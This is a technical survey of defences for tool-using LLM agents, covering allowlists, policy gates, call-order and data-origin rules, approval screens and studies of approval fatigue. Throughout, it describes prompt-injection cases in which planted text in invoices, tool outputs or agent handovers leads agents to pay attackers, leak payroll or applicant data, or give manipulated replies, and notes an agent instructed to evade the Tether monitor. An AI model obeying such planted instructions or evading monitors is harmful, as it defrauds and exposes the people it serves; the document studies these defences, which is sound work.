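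AgentSpec has no comparable figures, because Wang and colleagues tested it on dangerous requests from users, without injected instructions. In one test, an agent controlled a simulated household robot. Adding rules reduced the share of dangerous tasks it carried out from as much as 79% in a category to zero, and reduced its success on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%.

### Checks that raise task success

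Guardrails usually make agents somewhat less useful, but *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found a case where they made agents more useful. The study tested customer service agents on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench. The agents were told to follow the airline's policy, but the tools did not enforce it. For example, the cancellation tool would cancel any existing reservation, even one that was not eligible under the policy.

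In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed, the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error. They call these failures *silent* because the agent may tell the customer that everything went well, and the airline has no sign of a problem.

One paper adds four small checks, called *deterministic gates*. Each gate reads the tool name, the arguments and the current database, then allows or rejects the call. The gates block ineligible cancellations, incorrect baggage changes, any change to the number of passengers, and changes to a record the agent has not read.

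| Agent | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 5 runs per task | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 15 new runs per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, 5 runs per task | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The agents also became more consistent. GPT-4o mini solved 26% of the tasks in all five runs with gates, and 8% without them. The GPT-5.2 result is less certain, because nobody repeated the test and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

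Task success rose because the benchmark scores the final state of the database. A forbidden cancellation makes the task fail, but if a gate refuses the call, the reservation stays intact and the agent has a reason to change its plan. The gain was therefore larger on the 26 tasks where a gate rejected at least one call. GPT-4o mini's success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on those tasks and from 46.7% to 51.7% on the other 24, where the increase could be due to chance.

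For a gate to help in this way, several things must be true:

- The tool would otherwise carry out the forbidden action without an error.
- The arguments and the database are enough to determine whether the action breaks the policy.
- The agent actually attempts such actions.
- The agent can still complete the task correctly after a refusal.

The first condition did not hold for τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes. Gates lowered success from 62.5% to 57.8% on eight of these tasks. The difference could be chance, and Reddy and colleagues attribute it largely to a bug in one gate. The last condition did not hold on one airline task, where the agent kept getting the same refusal and never found a permitted alternative.

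The gates were also very uneven. Reddy and colleagues checked every refusal by five candidate gates, including one they left out of the final set:

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals | Change in success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | −2 points |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | +3 points |
| Basic economy fares (left out) | 18 | 15 | +6 points |
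| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | +4 points |

The last column shows the effect of removing one gate from the set of five. Only the cancellation gate improved task success. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals, even though it was as deterministic as the others.

Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. They also did not test whether repeating the rules forcefully in the prompt would work as well. A reminder probably would not help when a customer lies about the facts. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents succeeded in all 16 runs with gates and in at most one of 16 without them, because the cancellation gate checked the database rather than relying on the customer's story.

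*JevAct* also made some agents more reliable. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for all eight agents, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. On the airline tasks, it rose for four of six agents and fell for two.

Neither system is ready to serve as a security barrier. Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open, and *JevAct* sends a forbidden change back to the agent at most twice, then runs the next proposal without checking it.

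### Harm through permitted calls

An allowlist cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, such as planted text that leads an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. Similarly, in most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB, the harmful tools had names and descriptions that seemed to suit the task.

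The printing firm could also send an inflated invoice for €4,900. All four levels would accept the payment because the account would be correct and the amount within the limit. To catch the overcharge, the company would need to compare the amount with a purchase order. Without one, no allowlist can show that the invoice is inflated.

Free text is particularly hard to restrict. In the Slack example, Progent limits the recipient to the user but accepts any message. That is fairly safe because only the user receives it, but if the task were to write to a supplier, a planted instruction could make the agent add confidential information to a permitted message.

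### Tools too broad to restrict

An allowlist that permits a Python interpreter permits almost anything the computer can do. The remaining option is to inspect each program, which AgentSpec does by searching the code for suspicious features. In 750 risky coding tasks, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of them. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one in six flags was a false alarm.

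The results also varied by type of risk. The rules caught all 24 programs with careless random seeds, but only 3 of 25 with *side channels*, which leak information indirectly, for example through a program's running time. Searching for bad code is another form of blocklist, so it misses whatever the rule writers did not anticipate.

Tools that click on a screen have a similar problem, because their arguments are coordinates and the same position may hold a "Cancel" button in one window and "Pay now" in another. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot yet handle such tools. They suggest limiting clicks to the region of a permitted application, though this would not distinguish between two buttons in the same application.

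A developer can often avoid the problem by replacing a broad tool with several narrow ones. An assistant that pays invoices needs a payment function that takes a supplier and an amount, not a general connection to the bank. The function could look up the supplier's account number itself, so that the model never supplies one.

### Policies widened for convenience

Every refused call gives someone a reason to relax the policy. With Progent, a user may approve an expansion of the policy without understanding it, or set the system to approve all expansions automatically. Only 6% of policy updates on the AgentDojo benchmark needed approval, so users had few decisions to make. A company could also save past approvals as permanent permissions, but a mistaken approval would then apply to later tasks.

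Automatic maintenance can weaken a policy too. *JevAct*'s compiler drops a question if the model that answers it confidently reports a violation in more than 10% of a tool's calls during development. The filter is meant to remove questions that are hard to answer from the available evidence. But it uses no record of which calls were correct, so it could also drop a good question about a rule the agent often breaks.

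Fixed rules limit this kind of drift because a task policy cannot override them. Progent supports such rules and lets an organisation rank them by authority. A company could use a rule of the highest rank to forbid payments to unregistered accounts, and then neither the clerk nor the model could permit such a payment.

### Errors in generated checks

Models can write rules faster than people, but the rules may be wrong. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to write AgentSpec rules from examples. The rules caught 87.26% of risky programs that were not among the examples. They missed some of the others because o1 had listed only the sensitive files it had seen, not similar ones. For a household robot, o1 turned a vague warning about pouring liquids into a ban on all pouring, including watering a plant.

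Generated code can also have security flaws. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, built EVOLVE, a system that writes new Python checks for unfamiliar risks and stores them for reuse. They had a language model examine the checks for ten types of weakness from MITRE's catalogue. On average, over 20% of the checks written by the two models they examined, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, had a vulnerability. Among GPT-4o's checks for internet-connected devices, the share reached 50%.

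A check often handles text from an attacker. If it runs part of that text as code, the attacker can exploit the check itself, even when the check correctly refuses the tool call. Reusing the check can spread this flaw to many tasks.

EVOLVE runs each new check in an isolated container, and a second model audits it before the system stores it. The audit cut the share of vulnerable checks from 44.78% to 8.20% for DeepSeek's programming checks and from 15.89% to 1.87% for GPT-4o's finance checks. These figures may be too favourable, because language models repaired the checks and judged the result, looking for ten types of known weakness in both steps.

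A restricted rule language avoids much of this risk. A Progent rule is data that a fixed program interprets, so a badly written one can permit the wrong call but cannot open a file or start a process. AgentSpec and *JevAct* use Python functions, which can express more but need the same review as any other security code.

### Refused calls and upkeep

Running the rules takes almost no time. AgentSpec took about 3 milliseconds to evaluate its checks for a coding agent whose average run lasted 25 seconds. The main drawbacks are that the rules block some legitimate calls and that people have to keep the policy current.

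A check can be too disruptive to use. *JevAct* has one that stops an agent from transferring a customer to a person too early. For the airline, it flagged 26% of the transfers in conversations the agent had otherwise handled correctly, so the developers switched it off there.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well ActGov's policies work on unfamiliar tasks and tools. On the AgentDyn benchmark, an agent using DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 76.7% of ordinary tasks without a policy, 60.0% with the policy for AgentDyn, and only 10.0% with the policy for another benchmark, AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, success fell from 87.8% without a policy to 22.4% with the AgentDyn policy. No attack succeeded when the agent used the other benchmark's policy, mostly because it could do so little.

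A company that adds a tool or changes a procedure should therefore expect to update its rules and test them again on ordinary tasks. Nagaraja and Bahsi's cost level of 1 to 2 for a tool-call allowlist seems reasonable for a fixed list of tools, but is probably too low for argument and database rules that cover many changing tasks.

### When an allowlist removes the attack path

Nagaraja and Bahsi do not score an allowlist on its own. For the invoice attack, the right score depends on what the attacker can still do:

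| Allowlist | What the attacker must do | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Permits the payment tool with any account | Nothing extra | Attack complexity stays Low |
| Permits only accounts that match a pattern | Obtain an account that fits the pattern | High if this takes real effort for each target, otherwise Low |
| Permits only the printing firm's registered account | Change the register or control the firm's account | This attack path disappears |

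The register check blocks any payment to an unregistered account, however the planted line is worded. The company should therefore score the easiest remaining way to steal the money instead of this attack.

That may be an attack on the register. If anyone with an ordinary staff account can edit the register over the network, FIRST's formula gives an exploitability score of 2.84, assuming Low complexity and no user interaction. That is below the original 3.89 but above the 2.22 the company would get by raising the invoice attack's complexity to High. If only an administrator can edit the register, the score falls to 1.23.

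## Rules about the order of calls and the origin of data

A dispatcher that checks each call separately can permit every step of an attack. Suppose the office assistant may read the payroll file, because staff ask it about their pay, and may also send mail outside the company. An attacker writes in an invoice that the assistant should read the file and mail the contents to a stranger. Both tools are on the allowlist and both calls have valid arguments, so the dispatcher allows both and the payroll data leaks.

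Two kinds of rule can stop this. Sequence rules restrict which calls may follow which. Origin rules track where data came from and block a sensitive call that depends on disallowed sources.

### A rule about changed accounts

If an allowlist permits payments only to accounts in the supplier register, an attacker can still divert a payment by replacing the printing firm's account number there with their own. A sequence rule can prevent this by blocking payments to any supplier whose account number has changed since a clerk last verified the supplier, for instance by phoning a known number.

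The dispatcher can enforce the rule with a *state machine*, which stores one state for each supplier and updates it when certain events occur:

| Event | State afterwards | Next payment |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds the supplier to the register | Unverified | Refused |
| A clerk verifies the account by phone | Verified | Allowed |
| The assistant pays an invoice | Verified | Allowed |
| Someone changes the account number | Unverified | Refused |
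| A clerk verifies the new number | Verified | Allowed |

Temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, expresses the same rule in one line:

```
make_payment(s) requires: (no account change for s) SINCE (clerk verified s)
```

If nobody has ever verified the supplier, the condition is false and the dispatcher refuses the payment.

The rule works only if the history is complete. If an accountant edits the register in another program and the change isn't recorded in the dispatcher's log, the supplier stays "verified". Storing the verified number and comparing it with the current entry before each payment avoids this. The verification must also come from outside the agent. If the agent has a tool for marking suppliers as verified, an attacker can plant an instruction telling it to call that tool first.

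### LeanGuard

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a checkpoint that applies such rules to every tool call. Its policies are programs in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Three operators refer to the history:

- PREVIOUS: a condition held at the last relevant event.
- ONCE: a matching event happened at some earlier point.
- SINCE: a condition has held without a break since some event.

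All three depend on what has already happened, so a gate can evaluate them before a call runs. A rule can also apply only to events involving one customer or order, so that looking up one order does not permit a change to another.

A LeanGuard policy consists of permits, requirements and forbids. LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no forbid applies, and every relevant rule evaluates without error. The last condition matters when data is missing. For example, if a rule allows a refund when the order is "not cancelled", but the order has no recorded status, LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and refuses the refund. A program that treated "cancelled" as false when the status was missing would allow it.

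LeanGuard takes its facts from the company's database and a log of earlier events, never from text in a tool's output. In one example, an attacker plants a note in a tool's output, instructing a retail agent to charge a price difference to the attacker's gift card and claiming that the customer has agreed. LeanGuard blocks the call because the log contains no confirmation and the card is not on the customer's account. A real confirmation covers one exact call and works only once.

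Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard's verdicts always match a separate mathematical definition of the rule language. The proof does not show that the rules are right. An AI tool drafted the rules from each company's written policy and people corrected them, so any rule that both overlooked would be missing.

They tested five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on the customer service tasks of τ²-bench and on DTap, a platform for testing attacks on agents:

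| Test | No guard | LeanGuard, bare refusal | LeanGuard, refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls executed | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | – | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | – | 3.8% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | – | 12.5% |

The zeros on τ²-bench follow from the design, because LeanGuard's own policy defines which calls are forbidden. The 33 calls are more informative, because 17 of them broke a rule on order, which a check of the arguments alone would miss. When Sankar and colleagues ran the same tasks with Progent, whose rules cover tool names and arguments, 41 forbidden calls took effect, including 23 that broke a rule on order.

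Feedback consists of the rule that failed and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. It reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated themselves less. The share of cases in which agents met the missing requirement and then completed the action rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Most refused actions were never completed, though many of them should not have been completed.

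Lean can also search for a small change to a refused call and prove that the policy allows the changed call. Sankar and colleagues tried this on logs of finished runs. Of 252 calls refused because of a wrong argument value, the search repaired 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs changed the destination of a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the repairs, so the effect on task success is unknown.

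The DTap results come more from strict permissions than from rules about the order of calls. The agents were allowed to read records but not change them, so they could not book a trip or place a trade for anyone. Telecom is the fairest test because its ordinary tasks rarely require changes. There, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while the agents still completed about 75% of ordinary tasks.

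### Attacks that break no rule

On DTap, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard. In 158 of them, LeanGuard allowed no tool calls, and in the other 131 it allowed only calls that read data. The harm was in the agent's reply, which might misstate a bill, ask for passport details under a pretext, or give a manipulated diagnosis. A check on tool calls cannot stop such a reply. Among the customer service and travel attacks that DTap scores by the reply alone, the success rate fell only from 41.0% to 30.2% with LeanGuard.

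An attack can also succeed because the facts a rule checks are wrong. In the τ²-bench tests, a language model stood in for the screen on which customers confirm a change. It sometimes recorded a confirmation incorrectly, and LeanGuard then applied the right rule to a false record.

Rules on order can also block legitimate calls. "No outside mail after reading the payroll file" would stop the payroll leak, but it would keep the assistant from writing to the printing firm for the rest of the session. To tell the two messages apart, the dispatcher needs a record of what each one contains and where that content came from.

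### Labels for data

*Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and carries them through each step. An integrity label records whether the source is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may receive the data. When a step combines several pieces of data, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind. In *Kairos*, for example, combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data, and combining public and sensitive data gives sensitive data.

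For the altered invoice, the dispatcher could refuse any payment whose account number derives from untrusted data. It would then block the attacker's number, which came from the email, and accept the printing firm's number from the register. It would also refuse the firm's correct number if the assistant had copied it from the invoice.

In an ordinary program, software can trace which variables contribute to each result. But a language model's output may depend on anything in its context, so a cautious monitor has to assume that it depends on everything there.

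### A monitor written in Datalog

FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe, records each message, tool call and tool result as an event. It links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Policies are in Datalog, a database query language whose rules can refer to themselves. With simplified names, the policy against leaks is:

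```
untrusted(e) :- outside_source(e).
untrusted(e) :- depends(e, x), untrusted(x).
secret(e)    :- private_source(e).
secret(e)    :- depends(e, x), secret(x).
deny(a)      :- outside_mail(a), untrusted(a), secret(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The second line makes an event untrusted if it depends on another untrusted event, no matter how many steps back the source is.

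In Palumbo and colleagues' example, a user asks for a summary of a document from a vendor, and the document contains a planted instruction:

| Event | Labels |
|---|---|
| 1. The user asks for a summary | None |
| 2. The agent asks to read the vendor's document | None |
| 3. The document arrives | Untrusted |
| 4. The agent asks to read a private file | Untrusted |
| 5. The file arrives | Untrusted, secret |
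| 6. The agent proposes an email to an outside address | Untrusted, secret |

FORGE blocks the sixth event. It would allow the email if the agent had read only the vendor's document, because the email would then contain no secret. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, a prompt that forbade leaks failed in all five attack trials, while FORGE stopped all five attacks and still let the agent send a legitimate summary.

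Datalog can also express rules about the order of calls. In a system of agents that assesses drug risks, each agent needed a supervisor's approval before it queried a US government database. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it, and their answers were always correct in both conditions.

On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues compared two origin policies. One follows FIDES, an earlier information-flow system, and refuses any consequential call once the agent's context contains untrusted text. Their own "provenance" policy instead checks each action and its arguments, asking whether the user requested the effect and whether the target came from an acceptable source. The agent, GPT-4o, also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results:

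| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Reminder and a list of tools for each task | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| Reminder and FIDES policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Reminder and provenance policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Checking the origin of each argument instead of the whole context nearly doubled the number of completed tasks, with almost the same security. But the agent was more useful with the simple list of tools than with either policy. The extra protection is probably worth having for payments but hard to justify for an assistant that only manages a calendar.

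### CaMeL

CaMeL avoids labelling the whole context by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A planning model receives only the user's request and tool descriptions, and writes a Python program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes untrusted data whenever the program calls for it. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values each result came from, and checks a policy at every tool call.

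For the clerk's request, the planner might write:

```
mail     = read_mail("latest invoice from the printing firm")
amount   = quarantined_model("Find the total due", mail)
supplier = lookup_supplier("printing firm")
make_payment(supplier.account, amount)
```

The planted line reaches only the quarantined model, so it can distort the amount but cannot add a call or change the account. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee *control-flow integrity*, which means that the planner alone decides which calls run and under what conditions.

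Control-flow integrity does not protect the arguments. If the planner had taken the account number from the email, the program would run as written and pay the attacker. The policy at the payment call therefore has to require an account number from the register. It also needs an exception for the amount, which has to come from the invoice, perhaps with an upper limit.

Estimates of CaMeL's effect on task success vary widely. The AgentDojo figures given earlier suggest a small drop, but *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much larger one on the same benchmark. CaMeL's released code, run through an adapter, stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The team that ran this test had built a competing system, which completed 59, and an adapter can introduce failures of its own. The planning model's capability probably matters too. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an extension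 of CaMeL reduced task success less for stronger models.

This design makes some tasks harder. If a user asks the assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email, the planner has to write the program without reading the list. Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar problem, since the planner must plan in advance for every window that might appear. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, plans for such agents averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the defence.

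An attacker can also steer such an agent along a branch already in its plan. For example, most plans include a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent may click on an advertisement that imitates one. A policy cannot easily forbid this, for the same reason that an allowlist cannot easily restrict clicks.

### Tracking data through a shell

Origin rules are easiest to apply to typed tools. A call to `send_mail(recipient, body)` shows what will leave the company and where it will go, while a shell command may show neither.

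*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) infers a command's effects by running it in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into a few basic actions, such as reading, copying and uploading. It holds outgoing network requests until it has checked them, and it keeps file changes only if the policy allows every action.

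Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but refuses the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's label.

The labels are less exact than with typed tools. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data flowed between them, even if the script wrote only today's date. A search through every folder opens every file, including secret ones, and Tether treats the agent as having read them all. In tests on recorded runs of coding agents, this accounted for 17 of the 74 ordinary runs that Tether wrongly blocked.

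Those 74 were 4.7% of the ordinary runs, and Tether blocked all 344 runs that contained an attack. But these figures cover only runs in which Tether could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues classified 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other as requiring a judgement about content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious. Many other runs use databases or background processes, which Tether can block but cannot yet track. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy using benchmark runs, so it may block more legitimate work elsewhere.

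### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels spread easily and rarely disappear. After the office assistant reads one outside email, a cautious monitor marks everything the assistant writes as untrusted, and soon blocks every payment and message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term "label explosion" for when every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

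Dividing the work among several agents slows the spread of labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of tasks on different networks of agents. Labels spread less when there were more agents, when agents could pass data to each other directly instead of through a coordinator that picked up every label, and when only a few particular agents had the sensitive tools. No arrangement prevented the spread entirely, and the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. The simulation used no language models and counted calls with a sensitive label, so it does not show how many real tasks would fail.

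A single agent can get some of the same benefit by delegating to a subagent. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the subagent reads the untrusted data and returns its answer in a labelled container. The main agent can pass the container on without opening it, and the main agent's own label does not change. *APPA* (2026) keeps a separate label for each branch of the work but shares the record of completed actions across all branches. Its rules can therefore require both a trusted source and an earlier call, even if another branch made that call.

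Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels this way, but in 3.9% of episodes it dropped a label it should have kept. None of the 34 attack calls got past a FIDES-style policy that used its labels, but with so few calls, the true miss rate could be as high as about 8%.

People can also make controlled exceptions. *Declassification* lets the agent release particular sensitive data, and *endorsement* lets it treat particular untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. The limit on amounts from invoices is an endorsement. Each exception needs as much care as any other permission, because an attacker will look for data that qualifies for it.

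### Lost and wrong labels

Users will complain when an extra label blocks legitimate work, but a missing label lets an attack through without any sign of trouble. In FORGE, for example, a missing link between two events hides everything behind it.

Labels are often lost when data passes from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to summarise job applications and send the summary to a colleague. The first two treated a planted instruction in the database as untrusted data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. A revised protocol sends instructions and data separately. On a benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never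 with the revised protocol. The 0.2% figure is probably low because the attacks were not designed to exploit the handover.

Storage is another weak point, because if the assistant saves the planted line in its notes without a label, the line looks trusted the next day. *Kairos* therefore labels any place the agent writes to with the combined labels of everything the agent has read. Early versions of Tether did not track hard links, which give one file a second name. An AI agent instructed to evade Tether reached its goal in 40% of attempts at first, and in none after two rounds of repairs.

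Someone also has to assign the first labels. Treating every unlabelled source as untrusted saves work, but according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), it leads to silent over-blocking. If unlabelled sources are trusted instead, a single mailbox that someone forgot to label can let untrusted data past the policy.

### Attack complexity and user interaction

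Some sequence rules change neither attack complexity nor user interaction in the CVSS score. If a payment only has to follow a supplier lookup, an attacker can plant an instruction to do the lookup first, so attack complexity stays Low. The rule on changed accounts is stronger because an attacker who has altered the register must also get a clerk to verify the false number. This justifies changing user interaction from None to Required.

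Origin rules mainly affect the attack complexity rating. If every payment needs an account number from a trusted source and the origin labels are reliable, this attack path disappears, as it does with the register check. If an attacker can still succeed by finding a place where the system loses a label, a High rating is reasonable only if finding it takes real effort for each target. The user interaction rating changes only if the dispatcher refers doubtful calls to a person.

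Nagaraja and Bahsi score enforcement of the task sequence only in combination with other measures, so they give no separate value to compare. For attacks that cause harm through the agent's reply, neither rules about call order nor rules about data origin justify any change, because these attacks don't require a forbidden call.

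## Human approval before execution

An approval gate holds a proposed call until a person accepts or rejects it. It is most useful for calls that fixed rules cannot decide. For example, a genuine supplier may change banks and send an invoice with a new account number, and someone has to check that the account belongs to the supplier. A reviewer can phone the supplier to ask, but may also click "Allow" without reading the request.

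### From proposal to approved call

An approval takes five steps:

1. **Trigger.** A rule selects the calls that need approval, for example by tool, amount or the origin of an argument.
2. **Pause.** The software saves the proposed call and the state of the run, so that the agent can resume minutes or days later.
3. **Review.** A person receives the call and the facts needed to judge it.
4. **Binding.** If the person approves, the software records an approval for those exact arguments, valid once and until a set time.
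5. **Resumption.** The software executes the call if the approval still applies, and refuses it after a rejection or no answer.

The last two steps might look like this:

```
resume(request, answer):
    if answer.verdict != APPROVE or now > request.expires:
        return refuse("rejected, unanswered or expired")
    if fingerprint(request.call) != answer.fingerprint:
        return refuse("the call has changed")
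    if not policy.permits_now(request.call):
        return refuse("the rules no longer allow this call")
    use_up(answer)
    return execute(request.call)
```

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the tool name and all the arguments. If anyone changes the account number after the clerk approves the payment, the fingerprints no longer match. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the reviewer the arguments that the software recorded, not the agent's paraphrase, and checking again if the arguments change after the review.

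The expiry time matters because an approval depends on facts that can change. A clerk may approve a payment on Friday and learn on Monday that the supplier has cancelled the invoice. The second policy check catches only changes that the software can detect, such as a new entry in the register.

A rejection should include a reason where possible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, "Use the registered account" lets the assistant try again, while "Do not pay this invoice" should stop it from proposing the same payment in another form.

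### OpenAI's approvals interface

OpenAI's kit for building agents implements the pause and the resumption. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that a developer marks a tool with `needsApproval: true`. When the model calls that tool, the run records an *interruption* instead of executing it, and returns a list of interruptions with a resumable state. The application approves or rejects each one and resumes the same run from that state. In simplified form, the invoice payment would work like this:

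```
make_payment = tool(needsApproval: true, execute: send_to_bank)

result = run(agent, "Pay this month's invoice from the printing firm.")

for item in result.interruptions:
    if clerk_accepts(item):
        result.state.approve(item)
    else:
        result.state.reject(item)

result = run(agent, result.state)
```

If the clerk who must approve a payment is away, the application can store the agent's state and load it later. The approval gate also covers calls from nested agents, so an agent cannot avoid it by delegating the payment to a subagent. The stored state needs protection, because someone who can edit the pending call could change the account number after the clerk has approved the payment.

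The developer has to supply `clerk_accepts`. OpenAI's own example prints "Approval required" with the name of the tool, then approves every interruption in a loop without asking anyone. This demonstrates the interface, but a developer who copied it would have a gate that never blocks a call. Even if the developer replaced the automatic approval with a real question, the person answering would not see which order the agent wants to cancel, because the printed message omits the order number.

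OpenAI describes no expiry time for approvals, so an application that needs one must add its own. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to refuse the call if the review times out or the reviewer becomes unavailable. The same advice suits payments, though suppliers may then be paid late when a reviewer is absent.

### Two screens for the invoice

A poor approval screen for the altered invoice might read:

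```
The assistant wants to use make_payment.

[Allow]   [Always allow]   [Deny]
```

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to make a payment, and the agent prepares it with the wrong account number. If the approval screen omits the account number, the request looks right to the clerk because every other detail is correct. Choosing "Always allow" would also let every later payment through without approval.

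A better screen would be:

```
Pay €2,400.00 to an account that is not in the supplier register

You asked:            "Pay this month's invoice from the printing firm."
Account to be paid:   ends in 7731 (source: emailed invoice)
Registered account:   ends in 2204 (a clerk verified it by phone)
If you approve:       the bank sends the money today

[Reject]   [Open invoice]   [Open register]   [Pay account 7731]
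```

A company that allows payments only to registered accounts would refuse this payment automatically, without showing the approval screen. The screen is for companies that allow exceptions, such as paying a supplier that has changed banks. Its facts should come from the payment software and the register rather than the agent's description, which an attacker could influence to make a harmful request look routine.

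Hossain and colleagues tested how the approval screen affects people's judgment by showing each of 80 volunteers one of four screens and asking them to judge 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices, but a planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into the file. The final request, to send `report.csv` to the approved auditor, looks harmless without that history.

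| Screen | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instructions and a log of earlier steps added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing the same facts around the action's effect seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference from the log could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people did equally badly with the log and the reorganized screen, approving 7 of 30 harmful actions on each.

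The best screen described what would happen but did not label it a violation, so the study does not show whether a headline about an unregistered account would help more. Such a headline could be wrong if the software compares the wrong records, and Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken summary may lead people to stop checking.

### Why a 97% approval rate is hard to interpret

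In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. That article was about an automatic reviewer, which Anthropic launched in March, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

The high approval rate alone cannot show that many users click reflexively, although Anthropic interprets it as a sign that they do. Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous. A careful developer and a careless one could both approve 97% of them. The careful developer might reject all 5 dangerous requests and another 25 that are merely unhelpful, while the careless one might reject 30 at random and stop, on average, only 0.15 dangerous requests.

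The rise from 93% to 97% is equally ambiguous. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to know which requests were dangerous.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a controlled study to measure whether people approve dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were in a study and being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and no dangerous command ever ran.

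Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

There were enough testers to keep the 95% confidence interval for the 13.6% fairly narrow, from about 11.5% to 15.7%. The result is less certain to apply to real work. The testers were not working in their own codebases, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted, and some may have assumed that a test environment was safe. A developer with a week of unsaved work might read more carefully.

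The decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. But Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether a first mistake makes people more careful.

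Anthropic published these results to justify making its automatic reviewer the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. It also chose the commands and called them clearly dangerous without listing them. The test still provides much better evidence than an approval rate, because every tester received a command that Anthropic considered dangerous.

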